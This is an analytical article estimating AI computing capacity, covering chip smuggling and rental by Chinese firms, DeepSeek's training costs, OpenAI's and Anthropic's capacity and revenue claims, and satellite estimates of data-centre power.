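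The two models are not completely independent. Five of the alleged smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, although they account for only about 9,000 of the 157,000 chips. More importantly, the Financial Times investigation behind much of the resale evidence for 2025 repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers, so some of its $1 billion in sales may be the same hardware as in the indictment. Both models also make similar assumptions about the share of Blackwells. Some narrowing of the interval is still justified, because an error in the detection rate does not imply an error in the number of sellers. But for a reader who thinks one of the models may simply be wrong, without knowing which, an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million is more appropriate.

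Averaging pairs of draws from the two distributions also raises the median. Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate, so a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The published median is higher, at 660,000, because both distributions have long upper tails and an occasional very high draw pulls up the average of its pair.

### What customs data and other sources add

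Customs records provide a check that does not depend on journalists or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap because smugglers need to hide the shipment from the exporting country but can declare the servers on arrival in China, where selling restricted chips is legal.

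At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy servers with about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. That much from a single route makes a total far below 290,000 less plausible. The estimate is uncertain because two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and because not every server contains AI chips. The indictments may cover some of the same hardware, so adding this estimate to the 660,000 would risk counting it twice.

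Growing imports into Malaysia are much weaker evidence. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building data centres at the time, so many of those computers probably stayed there, and Chinese companies may have rented them legally.

Researchers who count only documented shipments find very little smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about half a percent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year. It counted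 only chips named explicitly in the records, and large smugglers are unlikely to name a banned chip on a customs form. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

An Nvidia spokesperson also gave a low figure, describing diversion as "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases cover only smuggling that prosecutors have found and charged, so this figure is at best a lower limit. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's compute.

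In November 2026, SemiAnalysis published a much higher estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. It said the US Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s. That would be between 2.1 and 3.8 million H100e, three to six times Epoch's median.

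The conversion assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. If it also covers the rest of the servers and the cooling, and these use as much power as the chips, the number of chips falls by half. SemiAnalysis's estimate is also almost a year newer than Epoch's, so it may include chips that arrived in 2026. Even so, half of the lower figure would be about 1.1 million H100e, well above Epoch's median. SemiAnalysis did not disclose the number or types of chips, so its figure is hard to test, but the figure is still a good reason to take the upper half of Epoch's interval seriously.

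Figures also change as people repeat them. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* credits Epoch AI with an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China by concealed routes in 2024 and 2025. Epoch's April report gives 466,000 chips, and the top of its interval is 1.1 million.

### Working backwards from demand

The day after Zakaria's count appeared, his colleague Nick Corvino published an estimate in ChinaTalk that started from what China uses its chips for. It also came to about 2.8 million H100e. The two worked separately and compared results only after finishing.

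Corvino first estimated the compute needed for inference, including chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations and surveillance. His largest category is businesses whose software sends requests to AI models through an API. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organisations used more than a trillion tokens a year each, and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. If each used only the minimum, the total would be about 290 trillion tokens a year. ChinaTalk assumes that one H100 produces 0.8 million tokens an hour, so producing that total would take about 41,000 H100s running all year. Corvino then added a guess for other American providers and assumed that Chinese businesses need 40% as much compute as American ones, which gives about 50,000 H100e for China.

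Casual chatbot users add little to the total, since about 300 million people sending a few short queries a day together need only around 1,000 H100e. Corvino is least sure about government surveillance, military and industrial uses, for which he allows 45,000 H100e. His total for inference is 237,000 H100e running continuously.

For training, he started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, and added 50% because he thinks Chinese developers understate their compute. He then estimated how many training runs and experiments other Chinese organisations carry out each year. The total is 298 million H100e-hours. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so the work requires about 128,000 chips.

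The rest of the calculation is short:

1. Inference chips are busy 55% of the time, so 237,000 ÷ 0.55 = 431,000 H100e.
2. Adding 128,000 for training gives about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino considers the minimum China needs.
3. Only 20% of the whole fleet is in use, so 558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e.

The last step multiplies the total by five, based on a 20% figure that comes from conversations and other people's estimates rather than measurements. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the total is 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it is 1.9 million.

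Corvino also applies the 20% inconsistently. He defines it as the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 he divides by it includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for most of the year. On average, 237,000 H100e are running inference and about 34,000 are running training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that total of 271,000 by 20% gives only 1.4 million H100e. To get 2.8 million from the same workloads, the share in use at a given moment would have to be about 10%.

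### Does the agreement mean anything?

The matching totals are weak evidence that 2.8 million is correct. Corvino's plausible range for utilisation allows any total from 1.9 to 5.6 million, which includes nearly all of Zakaria's interval, so almost any supply-side result would have matched some plausible utilisation rate. Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers, which makes deliberate adjustment unlikely, but the 20% utilisation rate was still not measured. The people Corvino consulted may also have had a rough idea of China's chip stock when they suggested a rate.

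The two totals also differ in scope. Corvino describes the 20% as a share of every chip China has purchased, including those still in transit, but Zakaria's total includes more than a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, and falls to 1.8 million without them. Rented chips are probably used more than purchased ones, since a company paying for capacity by contract has little reason to leave most of it idle. Corvino also counts demand from recommendation systems that run partly on specialised processors, which Zakaria does not count as AI chips.

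A fleet that is 80% idle is also hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement that it cannot meet demand for its chips. Both could be true if much of the idle hardware is in the wrong place, such as the poorly used local-government centres that CAICT described. Otherwise, probably either China has fewer than 2.8 million chips or Corvino has missed a large part of the workload. He acknowledges that missing a category of workload is always possible in this kind of estimate.

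The demand calculation is more useful as a lower limit. If Corvino has estimated China's workloads correctly, China could hardly run them with much less than 558,000 H100e. All the supply estimates are well above that figure.

### Chips rented in other countries

Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's count. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is about 37,500 H100e, so it would take about 27 deals of that size to reach Zakaria's median of about a million.

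ChinaTalk got that median by simulating the size of known projects, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The simulation then multiplies the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. As with smuggling, there is little evidence for the multiplier. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

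*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives much wider bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower bound comes from press reports and other public evidence of rentals. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million. King then subtracted the capacity that American AI developers use, which left about 11 million, and made further deductions to reach 9 million.

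The upper bound is not a realistic estimate, because Chinese companies would have to rent every available chip to reach it. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate, but they could be too low or too high. They miss secret rentals, and they can include capacity that does not exist yet, because Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved much of it in contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

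An analyst could easily count Megaspeed's chips in the wrong category. Business Today's *US China chip war escalates* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the company rents about 86,000 processors to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. These appear to be the chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. They count as rented compute, and only the 50,000 missing chips could count as smuggled. Treating all 136,000 imports as smuggled and then adding Megaspeed's rentals would count the 86,000 twice.

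It is also unclear how useful rented chips are. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk wrote in April that Chinese companies probably could not use rented chips for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is unconvincing because, although the chips in a cluster need fast links to each other, the engineers running it can be in another country.

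By November, ChinaTalk had changed its view. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found signs that six Chinese models had been trained on Blackwell chips. This suggests that leading Chinese developers use such chips, but does not show how many they have or whether they rented or smuggled them.

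The Commerce Department could learn how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad if it enforces an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres also have to answer questions about their customers. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so some rentals could move there.

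### China's share of the world's compute

China's share roughly doubles when rented and smuggled chips count as Chinese. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures and Epoch's estimate of 20 million H100e for the world at the end of 2025:

| What counts as China's compute | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 million | 7% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
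| The same plus smuggled and rented chips | 2.84 million | 14% |

ChinaTalk describes the last share as about an eighth, though 14% is closer to a seventh. King's bounds for rented chips would instead put the share between 12% and 54%.

The narrower counts agree fairly well with other sources. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips made by Chinese manufacturers other than Huawei. Removing those manufacturers' chips from the table's first row lowers its share from 7% to about 6%. China's share in Epoch AI's import data is about 10%, close to the 9% in the second row. China's official total for December 2025, about 1.6 million H100e on the 16-bit reading, is also close to that row's count.

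This agreement is stronger evidence than the match between ChinaTalk's supply and demand totals, because customs data and official statistics are at least partly separate sources. It gives some support to an estimate of roughly 1.5 to 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025. It does not help estimate rented chips, which all these sources leave out or assign to other countries.

Whether to count rented chips depends on the purpose of the estimate. A government that wants to know how many chips China would have left if it cut off China's access to foreign cloud services should leave them out. Someone forecasting the next Chinese models should include them. In either case, subtracting China's compute from the world total does not give the US total, because companies elsewhere own some of the rest and American customers could also rent some of the chips that China uses.

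Estimates of the rented share have changed quickly. The estimate was 36% of the total in April. In mid-November, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* still gave it as two-fifths, but about a week later ChinaTalk's new model put it at a fifth. That drop reflects a change in the estimate, not a sudden fall in renting. The Institute for Progress expects the share to be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

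If 1.2 million H100e of rented clusters are a fifth of China's total, ChinaTalk's new model puts that total at about 6 million H100e, more than twice the April estimate. ChinaTalk's lower rented share therefore does not imply less rented compute. Huawei's expected 2026 output is about 880,000 H100e, so new Huawei chips explain little of the increase in the total. Much of that increase may come from changes in the method or a higher estimate of smuggling.

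Legal imports could also grow sharply. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the United States approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved chips have not necessarily been delivered, however, and Fernholz reports that some 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong to enter mainland China. They would add about 600,000 H100e, more than all the legal imports in Zakaria's count.

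## How much compute does one company own, rent or use?

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for $5.576 million. A month later, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips and that its servers had cost $1.6 billion. Both can be true because DeepSeek gave the rental price of one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the purchase price of every server that DeepSeek and its parent company could use.

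### DeepSeek's $5.6 million and $1.6 billion

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
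| Post-training, which improves its answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

DeepSeek stated that the total excluded earlier research and experiments. Other developers count the same way. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a figure of $0.53 million from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, for one stage of training its M1 model. That stage used 512 H800s for three weeks, or 258,048 chip-hours at about $2 each.

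Commentators mistakenly treated $6 million as the whole cost of building V3. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) compares this to mistaking the cost of one part for the cost of the whole product. Their estimate for SemiAnalysis covers all the chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it. The two companies use these chips for trading, research and serving users as well as for training. Patel and colleagues estimate that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that operating them costs another $944 million.

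The $1.6 billion is 287 times DeepSeek's figure. A factor of 24 comes from counting 50,000 chips instead of 2,048, and the remaining factor of 12 comes from using the purchase price instead of about two months' rent. At $32,000 per chip ($1.6 billion divided by 50,000), the servers for V3's 2,048 chips would have cost about $66 million.

The cost of developing V3 would include failed experiments but not High-Flyer's trading, so neither figure measures it. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) says the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute in a large training programme. At that ratio, developing V3 would have taken at least $28 million of compute at rental prices, not counting salaries.

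### 50,000 Hoppers or 50,000 H100s?

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hoppers, a generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20. They objected to some commentators' claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. They thought it had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and had ordered many more H20s.

If the other 30,000 Hoppers were all H20s, each with 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, the fleet was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. The claim of 50,000 H100s therefore overstated DeepSeek's training capacity by roughly a factor of two, and by more if many of the H20s had not arrived. The claim was less misleading about DeepSeek's capacity to serve users, because the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

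Nvidia could not legally sell H100s to Chinese buyers after October 2022, so a DeepSeek fleet of 50,000 would have suggested large-scale smuggling. H800s and H20s were legal to sell to China when Nvidia designed them. SemiAnalysis' estimate still includes about 10,000 H100s, which DeepSeek must have obtained by some means other than a legal sale from Nvidia.

The estimate of the fleet is much harder to check than the cost of the V3 run. Patel and colleagues published the total and a rough breakdown, but for the details they referred readers to a model that SemiAnalysis sells.

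### Two ways to estimate a training run

An outsider can estimate the work in a training run from the model or from the chips. The first method multiplies the number of parameters, which are the model's internal numbers, by the number of tokens in the training data:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the chips perform about 2 FLOP per parameter to make a prediction and about 4 to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

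V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The formula needs this smaller, active number:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

The second method starts from the hardware:

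Training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. V3's pre-training took 2,048 chips about 54 days. Epoch AI (2025) assumed that each chip could do 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, so together they could have done at most 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by this maximum gives a utilisation of 23%. If DeepSeek had a faster version of the H800 that matches the H100's peak speed, utilisation was 17%.

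The two methods agree here because Epoch AI calculated the utilisation from the first method's result. Someone who knew only the hardware and assumed 40% utilisation would estimate 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 75% more.

Comparing the methods can still expose some false reports. If DeepSeek had claimed only a quarter of the chip-hours it reported, its chips would have had to run at about 91% utilisation, far above what developers achieve. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, and thought the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

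However, the check relies on DeepSeek's own count of training tokens. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can verify the number of parameters, but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Twice as many tokens would imply a utilisation of 46%, which is high but possible, so the check can't rule out that DeepSeek used twice as much compute without disclosing it.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter instead of the reported token count. This gives 13.4 trillion tokens, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Some of this agreement may be luck, because researchers developed the rule for models that use all their parameters for every token.

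The number of active parameters also explains most of V3's apparent advantage over Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that training Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, also 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The comparison is good evidence that DeepSeek's design was efficient, and it gives no reason to suspect that DeepSeek hid most of the training run.

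Estimators can sometimes use these formulas to work out which chips a developer had. The Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It didn't name the chips, but disclosed that each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham therefore ruled out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and thought the 910B, with 64, was more likely. LongCat has about 48 billion active parameters and trained on 35 trillion tokens, so it needed about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham calculated that 50,000 910Bs could have done this in about a month at 30% utilisation, allowing for time lost to failures. This makes Meituan's claim plausible, but Meituan did not disclose how long the run took.

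### What the European Union counts

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The act counts all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, let developers estimate the total with either formula.

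This convention can count compute that DeepSeek's chip-hours leave out. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers from one of its R1 reasoning models, and the compute for generating those answers would count. That compute would have to be about twice V3's pre-training compute to take V3 over the threshold. Mistakenly using V3's total parameters instead of its active ones would put it at six times the threshold. LongCat is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small error in its active parameters or tokens could change its legal status.

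### DeepSeek's later models

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, without reporting how much compute it had used. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek withheld the figure because it would have shown that the company had more chips than its public account suggested.

Epoch AI estimated R1's training compute from DeepSeek's description of its method. The main training stage had about 8,000 steps. If DeepSeek used 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, as in its earlier work, and answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. The stage would then have used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million at V3's cost per FLOP. Half as many questions would halve the estimate, but a second training stage could have doubled it, so Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for the whole process.

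At V3's utilisation, that stage would have taken the 2,048-chip cluster about ten days. DeepSeek therefore did not need a large number of undisclosed chips for R1's final training, though it may have used many more chips for the experiments that preceded that training.

Less is known about V4, which DeepSeek released in preview in April 2026. DeepSeek said that it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that the company had used them for some of the training. According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. An allocation may include chips that DeepSeek has not yet received.

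Cunningham considers Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia GB300 reasonable for serving users, but estimates that training takes eight to ten. For training, the same 16,000 chips would then be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. They could probably handle DeepSeek's current traffic and much of its post-training, but this does not show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek still appears to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

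### OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity

American developers often describe their compute in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. In April 2026 OpenAI sent its investors a memo comparing its capacity with that of Anthropic, a close rival. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* gives most of the figures, and Quartz adds OpenAI's forecast for the following year:

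| Date | OpenAI, GW | Anthropic as estimated by OpenAI, GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 | – |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| End of 2026 | – | 3–4 |
| Within a year of the memo | "low-double-digit" | – |
| End of 2027 | – | 7–8 |
| By 2030 | 30 | – |

In 2025, the only year with a figure for both companies, OpenAI's capacity was 36% larger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's 30 GW figure is for at least two years later than Anthropic's 7 to 8 GW, so comparing them doesn't show a fourfold lead. Anthropic would also reach 30 GW by the end of 2030 if its capacity grew 59% a year from 7.5 GW at the end of 2027. OpenAI estimates that Anthropic's capacity will more than double in 2027 alone.

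The 2030 target is also weak evidence of OpenAI's lead in 2027. If OpenAI grew by the same percentage each year from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it would have 5.7 GW at the end of 2027, less than its estimate for Anthropic. Its claim of a widening lead therefore depends on reaching the low double digits of gigawatts by the spring of 2027. It would then have more than twice the roughly 4 GW that its estimates imply for Anthropic at that point.

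### Planned, contracted and operating power

OpenAI's 30 GW was a plan. At the time of the memo, OpenAI had identified just over 8 GW, and a source told Key Context that the company had "line of sight" on another 14 GW. Neither figure covers the remaining 8 GW or so. OpenAI may not have signed contracts for the capacity it had "identified" or had "line of sight" on, and even contracted capacity may not be running yet.

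Anthropic responded by pointing to earlier remarks by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, about a new agreement with Google and Broadcom. According to Quartz, the agreement was due to supply about 3.5 GW from 2027, so adding it to Anthropic's 1.4 GW for 2025 would mix future capacity with operating capacity.

Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 shows how far commitments can exceed current use. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Its commitments are far larger, but there are several ways to add them up:

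- Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) gives minimum commitments to the three cloud companies that add up to $269 billion and run as late as 2036.
- Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts spending commitments to six partners at more than $500 billion.
- The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times total of up to $807 billion, which includes conditional agreements.

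Some of these contracts are easier to cancel than others. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes the terms of one from a filing by SpaceX, which rents capacity at two clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Three years at that price would cost $45 billion, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment is closer to $4 billion. A filing by TeraWulf, a data-centre company, records a lease of about 401 megawatts (MW) that will only become available in 2027 and 2028. Suppliers' filings like these help in estimating a company's rented compute, because the company itself may not disclose the terms.

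Anthropic's spending also provides a rough check on OpenAI's estimate of its compute. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt, or $7.6 billion a year if spread over five years. At that price, Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 would have covered an average of about 2.4 GW, and less after electricity and suppliers' profits. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimates of 1.4 GW in 2025 and 3 to 4 GW a year later. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate Anthropic's compute, but the spending does not suggest that its estimates were far too low.

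### What a gigawatt measures

Power figures can also refer to different parts of a data centre. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, while facility power includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts facility power at about 1.3 times IT power, and Epoch AI gives a range of 1.2 to 1.5 for the sites it now tracks. IT power and facility power are both maximums, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because equipment is sometimes idle or under maintenance.

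If OpenAI's figure of 1.9 GW for itself was facility power and its figure of 1.4 GW for Anthropic was IT power, OpenAI would have had about 1.5 GW of IT power and almost no lead. If the definitions were reversed, its lead would be larger than it looked. Neither Key Context nor Quartz reports which definition OpenAI used.

### Is Anthropic's revenue $30 billion or $22 billion?

Outsiders can use a company's revenue to help judge how much compute it can afford. In April 2026 Anthropic announced an annual run rate of more than $30 billion, meaning that its recent sales would total that much if they continued for a year. Within days, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees in a second memo that the figure was about $8 billion too high. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* points out that the resulting $22 billion would put Anthropic behind OpenAI,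 which had a run rate of around $24 billion.

Dresser's main objection concerned sales of Anthropic's Claude models through cloud companies. Anthropic uses gross accounting for these sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net accounting, it would record $80 of revenue and the same profit.

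Under accounting rules, whether a company reports the gross amount or only its own share depends on whether it is the principal, the company mainly responsible for providing the service to the customer. Anthropic holds that it is the principal in these transactions and should report the gross amount, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when customers buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and counts only its own share. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* calls both positions defensible under American accounting rules.

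They still disagree about the size of the effect. Dresser's $8 billion is 27% of $30 billion, but a person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net accounting would reduce its revenue by only 6% to 10%. Anthropic's filing suggests that the figure is between the two. Its fees to cloud companies and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The increase equals about 17% of its $16.3 billion in revenue. Total sales, marketing and partnership costs were $3.2 billion, so the fees can't have been more than 20% of revenue.

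Subtracting 17% to 20% from Anthropic's run rate leaves $24 billion to $25 billion, about the same as OpenAI's. Dresser was right that the accounting made Anthropic look much larger than OpenAI, but she probably overstated the effect. The corrected figures do not clearly put OpenAI ahead.

The filing also supports the gross figure. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, equivalent to $19 billion and $46 billion a year. A run rate of $30 billion in early April falls between those annual rates. But run rates are a poor substitute for audited revenue. A PitchBook analyst told Morningstar, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, that neither company's figures at the time would pass an audit by a major accounting firm.

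Anthropic later grew enough to be ahead of OpenAI whichever accounting method was used. Axios gives run rates of more than $65 billion for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI. Subtracting 17% from Anthropic's figure would leave about $54 billion.

### Estimating compute from satellite images

Satellite images can show whether a planned data centre exists and roughly how much computing equipment it can run. They can't show the chips inside, but almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes this heat is visible on the roof or beside the building at most large AI data centres.

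Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and fans, and measures the fans. It then estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and converts the total into IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The next step is to work out which chips the owner probably has, using records of its purchases and the date when the building opened:

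Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the servers and IT equipment)

For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI assumes that this overhead is 1.74. The last step is to convert the chips into H100 equivalents (H100e).

The cooling estimate can be very accurate. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow given in a permit implies about 212 MW. Overall, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Errors at new sites could be larger, because it adjusted the model using some of the same data it used to measure the errors.

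Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside.

### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei owns a group of data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 the group had 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using Ascend 910B and 910C chips.

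Epoch AI adds a building to its total only when the building appears to be running. In March 2026, it left out Building 4 because a crane was still standing over it and there was no water vapour above its cooling towers. By May, cars were parked outside and the fans had coloured smears in the satellite image. Satellite cameras can record different colours at slightly different moments, so the smears were a sign that the fans were turning. Adding Building 4 raised the total from 42 MW to 87 MW, and adding Building 5 in August raised it to 170 MW.

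If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the site has between 121 and 238 MW. With the same mix of chips, that is 58,000 to 113,000 H100e. The conversion to compute adds more uncertainty because Epoch AI assumes 76% of the server racks are occupied. The 76% figure is for the whole Horinger development area, which contains other companies' data centres. If Huawei had filled every rack, the estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e.

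Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is much larger, especially in computing power:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 13.7 |
| Compute per MW | 476 H100e | 1,175 H100e | 2.5 |

Each megawatt at Colossus 2 supports 2.5 times as much compute as one at Horinger, because Colossus 2's Nvidia Blackwell chips do more arithmetic per unit of electricity and Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of Horinger's racks are empty. If those racks were full, the ratio would fall to 1.9. Even then, comparing the sites by power alone would greatly understate Colossus 2's lead in arithmetic speed. Using gigawatts could also mislead in OpenAI's comparison with Anthropic, because Anthropic uses many Google and Amazon chips.

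The figure for Colossus 2 is more reliable than the one for Horinger. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) took the chip counts from SpaceX's stock-market filing, which lists about 440,000 Blackwells installed in three stages, and used the images to check whether each stage was finished. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW, within about 10% of the power estimated from the chip counts. Huawei has published no comparable count for Horinger, so Epoch has to infer the number of chips from the power.

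Horinger has about as much compute as the largest AI data centre in the world had two years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the largest in August 2024 was a Google site with 80,000 H100e, and that the compute of the largest site has doubled every seven months since. This compares only single sites, and Huawei or its customers could have many smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks its database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

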